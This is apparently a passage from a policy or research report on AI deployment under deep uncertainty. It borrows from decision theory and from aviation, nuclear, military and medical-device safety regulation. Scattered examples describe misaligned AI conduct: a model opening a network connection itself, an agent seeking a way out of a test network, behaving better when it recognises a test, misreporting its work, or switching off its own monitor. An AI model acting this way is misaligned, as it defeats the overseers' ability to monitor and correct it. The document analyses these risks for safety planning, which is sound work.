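Both methods have a weakness. Under maxmin, the most pessimistic estimate in the set determines the decision, so one engineer who can defend a figure of 0.0001 can stop the deployment. The Bayesian average depends on weights that may have hardly any data behind them. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) describes the dispute. Bayesians hold that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Other theorists reply that if neither history nor the available models are good enough,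 a single distribution implies knowledge that nobody has. It seems sensible to calculate both. If both lead to the same decision, the choice of method doesn't matter. If they don't, the developer knows that evidence about the upper end of the range is worth gathering.

### When the list itself is incomplete

Ellsberg's gambler doesn't know the proportions of the balls in the urn, but knows that every ball is red, black or yellow. A developer facing an unknown kind of behavior is more like a gambler who may draw a blue ball, or something that isn't a ball. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list names that different fields use for related problems, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics, and "bolts from the blue" in management.

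The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice is the standard one in economics, set out a decision as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. Savage knew that many decisions don't fit into such a table. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish several things that a decision maker may not know about it:

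- which column is the true one (state uncertainty);
- what an act would lead to within a column (option uncertainty);
- how good or bad a consequence would be (ethical uncertainty);
- which columns the table should have (state space uncertainty).

Not knowing what kind of behavior a model might show covers two problems. A developer who wonders whether its model deceives users has state uncertainty. The table has a column for deception, so the developer can look for evidence. If nobody has thought of the behavior, the table has no column for it, and nobody will design a test for it.

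Introducing *r* amounts to adding a column labeled "anything else". Bradley and Drechsler examine this fix. It works if the decision maker knows the range of possible consequences, but the new column has no firm probability and no definite consequence. They compare this to sweeping dirt from one part of a carpet into a bigger mound on another. If the consequences may be unforeseen too, the fix seems to fail, because an expected value calculated from a table is a poor guide for someone who doubts that the table is complete.

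The worked example assumes the easier case, since it assigns a value of 1,000,000 units to an unlisted catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for mass death, which is a familiar consequence even if the behavior that leads to it is new. It is harder to defend for a gradual loss of human control over later models, which people may not know how to value or even recognize.

Karni and Vierø (2013) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when people think of a new possibility, they keep the relative likelihoods of the possibilities they already had. Suppose engineers find a strange network connection in a test log. They think there is an 80 percent chance that software was misconfigured and a 20 percent chance that a tester made a mistake. Then someone suggests that the model opened the connection itself, and the engineers give that a 10 percent chance. The older explanations fall to 72 and 18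 percent, so misconfiguration is still four times as likely as a tester's mistake.

The rule gives the engineers no reason to assign the new explanation 10 percent instead of 1 or 50. Some philosophers, including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, also reject it as a general rule, and the example suggests why. If the model could have opened the connection only because a tester had left network access on, the new explanation may well make the tester's mistake more likely relative to misconfiguration.

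Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things that they can't yet imagine. These people have a belief about how likely a discovery is, and they assign a value to consequences that they can't describe and that may not exist. This gives *r* a basis in the theory of choice. But in this theory, we infer these quantities from people's choices. If a developer deploys the model in the worked example, we can infer that it is acting as if *r* times the loss were less than 65 units, but not that it is right to do so.

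Bradley and Drechsler consider how to act when facing unforeseen contingencies a largely open question, though they mention the economist David Kreps's proposal that people who anticipate such contingencies show it by preferring flexibility. Hosting a model instead of publishing its weights keeps this flexibility, even for behavior that nobody could have described beforehand.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

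The science policy researcher Andy Stirling sorts the same difficulties with a simpler grid, which asks how well people understand the probabilities and how well they understand the possible outcomes. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, names the four combinations as follows:

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well understood** | Risk | Ambiguity |
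| **Probabilities poorly understood** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty. Stirling uses "ambiguity" for cases where people disagree about how to describe or value an outcome, even one that has already happened. The disagreement over whether a $5 billion cyberattack counts as a catastrophe is an example. The base example is a case of risk because its numbers are firm. Giving *r* a range makes it a case of uncertainty, and a behavior that nobody has imagined is a case of ignorance. Stirling doesn't intend the grid as a strict classification, and in practice the four conditions usually occur together.

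Chemicals that had seemed inert damaged the ozone layer, and the cattle disease BSE spread by a route that officials were slow to accept as possible. Stirling points out that early formal assessments listed neither harm as a possible risk. Calculating the listed risks more carefully would not have revealed either one.

Formal estimates can look much more reliable than they are, even when the outcomes are familiar. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A single estimate of *r* with a narrow range is therefore not much reassurance.

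Stirling's remedies for ignorance include looking at proxies for possible harm. A regulator may not know what a new chemical does in the body but can measure whether it spreads, persists and accumulates in living things. Similarly, an evaluator without a list of a model's possible behaviors might still ask how many systems it can reach, how long it can act before anyone checks and whether people can undo what it does.

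Suppose the developer first offers the model to a tenth of its users. If the benefits and dangers both shrink tenfold, deployment is worth 6.5 − 100,000*r*, which reaches zero at the same *r* as before, so the smaller release is no easier to justify unless the developer learns something from it. Now suppose the trial runs on an isolated network, which restores the missing limit on losses by capping the damage from any behavior at 1,000 units. If *r* is now the chance of that damage, deployment is worth 6.5 − 1,000*r*, which reaches zero at 0.0065, a hundred times higher than before.

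The developer must still be sure that the limit is real, as the mistaken internet connection behind some of the 2026 hacking incidents showed.

### When ignorance cancels out

So far the calculation has given withholding a value of exactly 0, but withholding could also have consequences that nobody has listed. For example, the model might have helped someone stop a pandemic. Let *w* be the chance that withholding leads to a catastrophe that deployment would have prevented. The advantage of safeguarded deployment is then 65 − 1,000,000(*r* − *w*). If *r* and *w* are equal, they cancel, and the advantage is again 65 units.

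Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains when this kind of cancellation is justified. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator, but not helping her could lead to the same result through an equally plausible story. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. The helper has no more reason to fear one story than the other, so the expected consequences cancel, even though the actual consequences don't and will almost certainly come to dwarf the good of helping her.

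In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think that they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, we can't justifiably assume that they balance.

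The mere possibility that a model might do something strange is a case of simple cluelessness, and a developer may treat it as cancelled by the equally unsupported possibility that the world might need the model. Once there are specific reasons, the two no longer cancel. Earlier models may have shown unintended behavior in tests, and deployment would give the new one many more chances to act. In favor of deployment, defenders may need the model against attackers who already have a similar one. If *r* − *w* could be anywhere from −0.0002 to 0.0002, the advantage of deploying could be anywhere from 265 to −135 units.

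Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better under every reasonable set of probabilities, so the developer may either deploy or withhold. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better under even one of them, so the developer may do neither. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate which act is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable, though it doesn't help anyone make them.

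Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people do it without being paralyzed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. A developer can ignore the unlisted consequences of deploying only if it has no particular reason to think they are worse than those of withholding.

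### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for dangers that science has not yet established. Stirling considers the 1992 Rio Declaration's version the most widely accepted. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This version doesn't require a ban. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a more demanding thesis, under which people have a duty to prevent possible damage, or keep it within a permissible limit, even if they know only that its probability is above zero.

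The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky acts also forbids precautions. In the example, *r* and *w* are both above zero, so a developer with a duty to avoid every possible catastrophe could neither deploy nor withhold. Critics have also pointed out that the principle would prohibit most clinical trials, including trials of drugs that turn out to save lives.

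Stirling replies that precaution should apply equally to every option, including doing nothing, and that it can lead to monitoring, licensing or containment as easily as to a ban. This answers the objection that precaution simply means stopping things, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do when every option carries some threat of catastrophe.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that any version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed and what precaution should follow. He also requires consistency, meaning that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

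A version of the precautionary principle that counts any conceivable path to catastrophe blocks both deploying a model and withholding it, so it fails Steel's requirement. A version that counts only paths supported by evidence, such as tests in which similar models behaved dangerously, may block deployment but allow withholding if nobody can name a catastrophe that the model is needed to prevent. If attackers already have comparable models, somebody can name one, and this version may block withholding too. The developer should then look for an option that passes, such as releasing the model only to defenders.

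Steel's version withstands Sunstein's objection, but because it demands evidence, it is useful only against kinds of behavior that people already suspect. It is nearly useless against a kind that nobody has imagined, since no evidence can point to it. To guard against unimagined behavior, the developer has to rely on limiting the possible loss and keeping its options open.

The two sides also agree more than the dispute suggests. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes, under which regulators may guard against the worst case if they can't assign probabilities. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and therefore can't serve as a decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) disputes that argument.

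### How much the worst cases should count

Economists had a similar dispute about climate change. It concerned *fat tails*, distributions in which the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses get larger. If a loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total approaches a limit. If it is only ten times less likely, each step adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing for as long as larger losses are possible.

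In 2009, Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic climate change may be like this. People have too few observations to know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable. If welfare also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss has no upper bound. The result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis then depends mostly on where the analyst caps the loss.

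William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's aversion to risk. Taken literally, it implies that society should spend almost everything it has on reducing any tiny chance of ruin, which no society does. He also argued that people can learn about the climate and change policy before the worst happens.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result shouldn't drive policy, and it doesn't arise here if even extinction is a finite loss. But Weitzman's worry about the cap remains. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10 million units instead of 1 million, the listed danger alone reduces the value of safeguarded deployment from 65 to 20. The break-even value of *r*, the highest unlisted chance that the developer can accept, then falls from 65 in a million to 2 in a million, so a tenfold increase in the assumed loss reduces it more than thirtyfold.

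Nordhaus's point about learning, like the option of withdrawing a hosted model, helps with harms that build up gradually. But a developer has to judge the risk of a first-day catastrophe before deploying the model.

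## How do older safety fields decide which gaps can stay open?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and medical devices also have to judge the risk of a disaster before a machine goes into use, usually with some questions still open. Over several decades they have written rules for which questions can wait. Some rules rank hazards, others rank gaps in knowledge, and others set conditions for running a machine while engineers work on a known problem.

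### Grading hazards

The US military grades hazards with a table in *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard's severity and probability, then use the table to find its risk level. The figures in the first column are the standard's suggested chances of an accident over the life of one item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
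|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10 percent or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 to 10 percent) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1 to 1 percent) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1 percent) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", covers hazards that can no longer occur. Catastrophic severity starts at a single death or a $10 million loss, according to a tutorial for NDIA, a US defense industry association. California and OpenAI both set much higher thresholds for catastrophe.

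The risk level determines who may accept the risk, and no level rules out a system outright. A program manager can accept a medium risk, but the decision on a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military service concerned.

The standard dates from 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to September 2023. A 2024 presentation to NDIA reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force might prepare a revision, 882F. Version E still seems to be current, since a May 2026 safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, cites it.

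### Where risk matrices go wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that tables like this one can put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a 0.0009 chance of a $9 million loss has an expected loss of $8,100, and the military table rates it medium. A hazard with a 0.000002 chance of a $10 million loss has an expected loss of only $20, but the table rates it serious, because $10 million counts as catastrophic and both probabilities count as remote.

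The errors can also be systematic. Suppose we measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose also that worse hazards are rarer, so that the probability is always 0.75 minus the severity. A hazard with severity 0.35 and probability 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.14 and counts as low. One with severity 0.05 and probability 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.035 and counts as medium. Every "low" hazard on this line has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so a manager who used the matrix to choose between them would do worse than one who chose at random.

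Defenders of matrices have proposed better designs. E. S. Levine argued in 2012 for logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies probability or severity by the same factor. Hazards with equal expected losses then lie on straight diagonal lines, which the cells can follow more closely. Nijs Jan Duijm recommended in 2015 that analysts plot hazards on continuous scales and use colors to show priorities. Another reply is that a matrix need not rank hazards by expected loss, since people may reasonably want more protection against one accident that kills 100 people than against 100 accidents that kill one each.

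These replies are good enough for a first sorting of ordinary hazards. They don't help much with catastrophic AI risks, because the top severity category has no upper limit. One death and a million deaths fall in the same column, so the matrix can't show which deserves more attention. A developer who wanted to use one would need several more columns at the severe end and would still need a probability for each hazard.

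### Why software gets a different table

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because they have watched many similar pumps wear out. Software fails without wearing out, because a bug is in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever an input triggers it. According to the military standard, as quoted by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, most software is specific to one application, and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware.

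For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hazard. *Autonomous* software controls dangerous hardware without leaving anyone able to intervene before an accident. *Semi-autonomous* software leaves time for a person or an independent safety mechanism to intervene. *Redundant fault-tolerant* software can give a dangerous command, but several independent protections guard against it. *Influential* software only supplies information that people use to make decisions.

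A presentation to NDIA reproduces the resulting table, in which 1 calls for the most thorough checking:

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At level 4, they only need to run safety tests. If they don't finish the required work, they assign a risk level instead, a step listed in another presentation to NDIA. For level 1 software, that risk level is high, and a senior official has to accept it. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system even if nobody has found a fault.

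This approach suits AI agents in one respect, because developers can often establish what an agent has access to before they know how it tends to behave. An agent that can change a hospital's drug doses with nobody watching is autonomous. If it can only propose changes and a pharmacist has time to check them, it has less control. However, the pharmacist's check alone doesn't lower the level of a hazard that could kill someone, because moving a catastrophic hazard from 1 to 2 in the table takes several independent protections.

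A large language model probably couldn't pass level 1. Engineers can read the short program that runs the model, but they can't yet work out from the weights everything the model will do. Under the standard's rule, the model's contribution to the risk would count as high until someone found another way to do the analysis.

The table works less well for misuse. A chatbot that only produces text would count as "influential", which puts it no higher than level 3. That rating makes sense if the person reading the text wants to avoid an accident, but someone building a weapon wants to cause harm.

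### One in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for large passenger aircraft require that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Official guidance defines "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators got this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left a limit of one accident per billion hours for each.

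Test flights can't confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, because reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of parts.

The ban on single failures applies even if the calculated probability is tiny, so it gives some protection when the calculation is wrong. But two components only back each other up if they fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures in the same hour would happen once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. If one failure in a thousand also disables the backup, the rate rises to about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

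Reactor engineers have made a related mistake. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, points out that a relief valve at Three Mile Island and the valve behind it were each exempt from the strictest rules because the other existed. An AI developer could do the same by testing a model less because a monitor watches it, and testing the monitor less because the model seems safe. If the monitor is a copy of the model, an input that misleads the model may well mislead the monitor too.

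Aviation doesn't assign failure probabilities to software either. Under the industry standard DO-178C, the severity of a possible failure determines how much evidence developers must produce. For the most critical software, they must show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision the code makes. This requirement is demanding for a flight computer, but it is nearly useless for a language model because the code that runs the model makes few such decisions. A handful of prompts might exercise most of that code while leaving almost all of the model's behavior untested.

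### Ranking what nobody knows

The *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* (PIRT), a method from nuclear engineering, starts from a list of things that experts may not understand well enough, whereas the methods described so far start from a list of hazards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, uses PIRT to plan research and develop rules. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes a process in which staff define a technical issue and an objective, and specialists review existing knowledge. A panel of experts then brainstorms phenomena that might cause trouble and ranks each by its importance to safety and by how much is known about it.

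Suppose the scenario is a broken pipe that drains the cooling water from a reactor. The panel first chooses a safety measure, which engineers call a *figure of merit*, such as the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel reach. The experts then list everything that might affect that temperature, such as how fast the water escapes and how well steam cools the tubes. They give each phenomenon a score for its effect on the temperature and another for how well people understand it. The phenomena that score high on importance and low on knowledge become the research priorities.

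The panels are often small. Hamburger describes an exercise on violent electrical faults in nuclear plants in which NRC staff guided a panel of six international experts.

In 2008, for example, a panel led by Timothy Burchell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a ranking of 42 phenomena that could cause problems with the graphite in the cores of some proposed reactors. The panel rated only five as both very important and poorly understood, including how graphite slowly deforms under stress and radiation and the risk that broken graphite might block a cooling channel. It rated another nine as very important but moderately well understood, and gave twelve low priority.

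The panel wanted data on the new grades of graphite but expected most of it to confirm known trends, because engineers had used graphite in reactors for more than 60 years. The panel therefore faced mainly ignorance of outcome. Filling in the knowledge column would be much harder for a new AI model, because experts might rate their knowledge of a behavior as high after seeing it only in earlier models.

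An AI developer could still use the method. Suppose that a coding agent works overnight on a test network, and that the safety measure is the number of real systems it changes outside its task. A panel might produce this table:

| Behavior | Importance | Knowledge | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes ordinary bugs | Low | High | None |
| Uses odd wording in its reports | Low | Low | None |
| Uses passwords that it finds in files | High | Medium | Second |
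| Looks for a way out of the test network | High | Low | First |

The odd wording stays a tolerated unknown because it hardly affects the safety measure. It might matter a good deal under a different measure, such as whether supervisors can follow what the agent did. The classification therefore depends heavily on the first two steps, which come before any scoring.

A high research priority is not by itself a reason to delay deployment, because the scores don't reflect the resources needed to answer a question or whether a safeguard would make it safe to leave the question unanswered.

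The method can also help people decide what to leave out. When the NRC wanted to model the risks of a reactor that was shut down or running at low power, a full model would have taken too many resources, so it used the ranking process to choose which operating states to include. However, a panel can't rank a phenomenon that none of its members has thought of.

### Dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed

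A driver-assistance system can cause a crash even if every part works as designed. For example, a camera might fail to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards of this kind, and it divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

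Before anyone notices the problem with the truck, that scenario is in area 3. When a tester discovers the problem, the scenario moves to area 2. If engineers then add a radar that detects the truck, or stop the system from operating in such light, it moves to area 1. The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers can check area 2 by testing the scenarios on their list. To find the scenarios in area 3, they use long drives on public roads, randomly generated simulations and deliberate searches for unusual combinations. They also keep monitoring the cars after they go on sale. Because area 3 will never be empty, the standard requires a manufacturer to argue that what remains in it is rare or mild enough.

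Test driving alone is a slow way to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States.

The rate at which surprises turn up is also informative. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If testers observe *N* sessions, and *N*₁ kinds of misbehavior appear in exactly one session each, then the chance that the next session shows a kind they have never seen is roughly:

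*P*(new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Suppose testers run 200,000 sessions with an AI model and see six kinds of misbehavior exactly once each. The estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 6 in 200,000, or 0.003 percent. In a million similar sessions with real users, about 30 would show a kind of misbehavior that never appeared in testing. Testers can therefore roughly estimate how often unseen kinds of misbehavior will occur without having to describe them.

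However, the number measures only how often new kinds appear, not how harmful they are. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognize misbehavior when they see it. Even when a behavior is familiar, such as the failure to brake for the white truck, the condition that triggers it may be unknown. A developer may know that its model sometimes exceeds its instructions without knowing which of millions of possible situations will make it do so.

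### Licensing reactors with open questions

In June 1978, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his colleague John Abbotts asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing any nuclear plant until it had resolved every important generic safety issue affecting that plant. A generic issue is one that many plants share, and the NRC had a list of 133. In *Proposed Reply to Messrs. Nader and Abbotts* (1978), Edson Case, acting director of the NRC office that regulated reactors, recommended refusing the request. The draft reply explains how the office's staff sorted new safety issues.

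Some issues needed immediate action, as in 1975, when the NRC made some reactors run at lower power because parts around the fuel were wearing. Others needed interim measures, such as more frequent inspections, while engineers studied them. In most cases the staff judged that existing safety margins were large enough for plants to keep running during the study. Case added that only about 40 of the tasks on the list concerned whether safety requirements should be stricter. The rest included environmental questions, clearer guidance and possible relaxations of the rules.

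Nader and Abbotts objected that waiting makes the eventual choice worse. If a study shows that plants need changes, the regulator must either exempt existing plants or order expensive rebuilding. They also thought the work was too slow. At the pace the NRC planned for 1979, it would not finish the two highest categories until 1985, even if nobody discovered another problem.

In December 1977, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a plan for "unresolved safety issues", according to the NRC's *Appendix G*. The NRC narrowed more than a hundred candidate issues to 17.

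An appeal board inside the NRC had meanwhile ruled on how to treat unresolved issues at a single plant. Its 1977 decision, ALAB-444, concerned permission to build the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The NRC staff had to describe each significant generic issue in their safety report, give either a solution or a program for finding one, and explain why the project could go ahead in the meantime. The board accepted three kinds of explanation. The staff could show that they had already solved the problem for that reactor, that they could reasonably expect a solution before it started up, or that the problem wouldn't affect safety for several years and there would be other ways to protect the public if it was still unsolved by then.

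In 1978 the board ruled on the North Anna plant in Virginia (ALAB-491). The plant was seeking permission to operate, so the hope of a solution before startup was no longer enough. Each problem had to have a fix that worked at that plant, be removed by a restriction on operation, or arise only late in the plant's life.

In NRC's *Discussion of Sua Sponte Review Standards* (1978), a meeting transcript, a commission lawyer explains that the board had gone through the record issue by issue and was satisfied on all but one, the danger that a disintegrating turbine might throw heavy fragments at the reactor. The board didn't need every scientific answer, but the missing explanation on this issue blocked the matter, and it asked the staff for a sworn statement.

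Later in 1978, a licensing board considering the Tennessee Valley Authority's Yellow Creek plant listed seven grounds for going ahead. The table combines the last two and adds a rough counterpart for an AI model.

| Ground for going ahead | What an AI developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| The staff have solved the problem for this reactor | Safeguards already control the behavior in this model |
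| A solution is likely before the reactor operates | A fix will be ready before release |
| The problem won't affect safety for years, and other protections will then be available | The harm would build up slowly enough for the developer to withdraw the model |
| Current standards seem adequate, and the study should confirm this | Strong existing evidence applies to this model |
| The event is too unlikely to be credible | The chance of the behavior is extremely low |
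| The work would only clarify or improve adequate rules | The answer would not reveal a new danger |

The first three grounds fit AI quite well. A developer can use the third for gradual harms from a hosted model, though not for a pathogen or for published weights. The fifth is the most dangerous to apply to AI, because a developer will rarely have enough evidence to call an untested behavior incredible.

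### Issues closed on paper

*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* sharply criticizes these decisions. The Yellow Creek board listed its grounds but said it had not independently checked whether the staff's descriptions were accurate or their plans sufficient. If nobody contested an issue, the staff needed only a plausible reason for going ahead. Meanwhile, construction continued, and refusing the plant a license became more expensive each month. In 1979, a federal appeals court accepted that this pressure might be real in some cases but declined to presume that the NRC would give in to it.

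One of the 17 issues was the chance that a reactor might fail to shut down automatically when something went wrong. An NRC report in April 1978 raised doubts about whether existing shutdown systems were reliable enough. The staff chose to study the problem further, partly to consider the cost of changes. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. The NRC adopted a rule on the problem the following year.

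It can also be unclear what "resolved" means. The 1980 article quotes a letter in which the chairman of the NRC's advisory committee said some items had been resolved only "in an administrative sense". Engineers had yet to finish the technical evaluation or put the solution into practice. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. One issue, about pumping water back through the reactor after an accident, had come up again four times in the 11 years since it was declared resolved.

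Case defended continuing to study a resolved issue, arguing that a regulator should keep improving its requirements. That is a fair answer to the complaint that research continued, but not to POGO's complaint about fixes that the plants had not made. An AI developer that keeps a list of open questions needs to record separately whether it knows what to do about each one and whether it has done it.

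Someone also has to be able to reopen a question. At the December 1978 meeting, the commissioners discussed rules that limited licensing boards to raising uncontested issues "sparingly" and in "extraordinary circumstances". Commissioner Peter Bradford wanted to remove those words because the North Anna board seemed to feel restrained by them. The lawyers replied that they knew of no board that had found a serious safety issue and declined to pursue it. If nobody contested an operating license, though, no board would re-examine issues that had stayed open since construction began.

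### Listing known defects

Makers of medical devices often finish a product with some software bugs still in it. In guidance issued in 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to list these "unresolved anomalies" when they apply to sell a device. For each one, the maker describes the problem, how it was found and, if possible, its cause. The maker also assesses its effect on safety and effectiveness, including possible effects on the device's operators, and justifies leaving it unfixed. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores it.

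Suppose an infusion pump sometimes shows the wrong date after a battery change. The maker might reasonably leave the bug alone if the date appears only in a maintenance log, but the bug could lead to an overdose if nurses use the date to work out when a patient last received a drug. The maker can't classify the bug without knowing how people use the date.

AI developers already publish many known flaws in system cards. The FDA format would add a reason for leaving each flaw unfixed and an estimate of its possible consequences. Explaining the cause would be the hard part. An engineer can often trace a wrong date on a pump to a line of code, fix it and check that the date is now right. If a model occasionally misreports its work, further training may make that rarer without eliminating or explaining it, and may change other behavior. The entry for such a flaw would need a measured rate, the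 test conditions and the sample size.

### What is different about AI models

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure depends on decades of accidents, and the graphite panel could draw on 60 years of experience. AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and they can't wait for one. They can build a failure history from smaller incidents, with work like Anthropic's search of old transcripts after the hacking incidents of 2026. But those transcripts came from older models, and a record of break-ins during tests is weak evidence about the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen.

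A reactor also keeps roughly the same design for decades. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the same model can behave differently when a customer gives it new tools or instructions. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem with AI-enabled devices. It now lets makers submit a plan for future changes, with the tests each change must pass, so they don't need a new application every time. This works for changes the maker can describe in advance. An AI developer could use such a plan for routine updates, but a large gain in ability would still call for a new assessment.

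Frequent change helps in one way. Nader and Abbotts worried about rebuilding finished power plants, whereas a company that hosts a model can add a filter for every user in a day. Because problems with a hosted model are easier to fix later, its developer can reasonably leave more questions open than a reactor builder can. The developer loses this advantage once other people have the weights.

Failure probabilities are less useful for a model's safeguards than for pipes, because some users deliberately look for weaknesses. Suppose one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard. If people sent prompts at random, the safeguard would hold 99.9999 percent of the time. But once somebody finds a prompt that works and posts it online, the safeguard may fail for nearly everyone who wants it to. The developer needs to know how long a determined person would take to find a weakness, and how quickly staff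 could notice and close it.

Finally, unlike a turbine, an AI model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Its clean results would then be poor evidence for a knowledge score or an estimate of surprises. This problem affects the military's control categories less, because engineers assign them according to what the software can affect and whether anyone can stop it. Engineers still have to check that the means of stopping it work. An agent that can switch off its own monitor belongs in the autonomous category, even if the design documents show a person in charge.

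## Which open questions do AI safety frameworks treat as blocking?

The largest AI developers have written their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for deciding when a danger must hold up a model. These rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A company may delay deployment if nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, but usually not over questions about abilities for which it has set no threshold. Much of the sorting therefore happens when the company chooses its thresholds, before it tests any model.

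### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used the framework in September 2026 to rate its model Astra, although it had announced a rewrite the month before. Under version 2, OpenAI makes a capability a *Tracked Category* if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
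- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, for example by killing thousands of people.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

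The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable follows the same logic as the economists' case for waiting before an irreversible step, since OpenAI can wait until after release to learn about slow, repairable harms. Because the baseline is set at 2021, a danger still counts as new after a rival releases a model that poses it.

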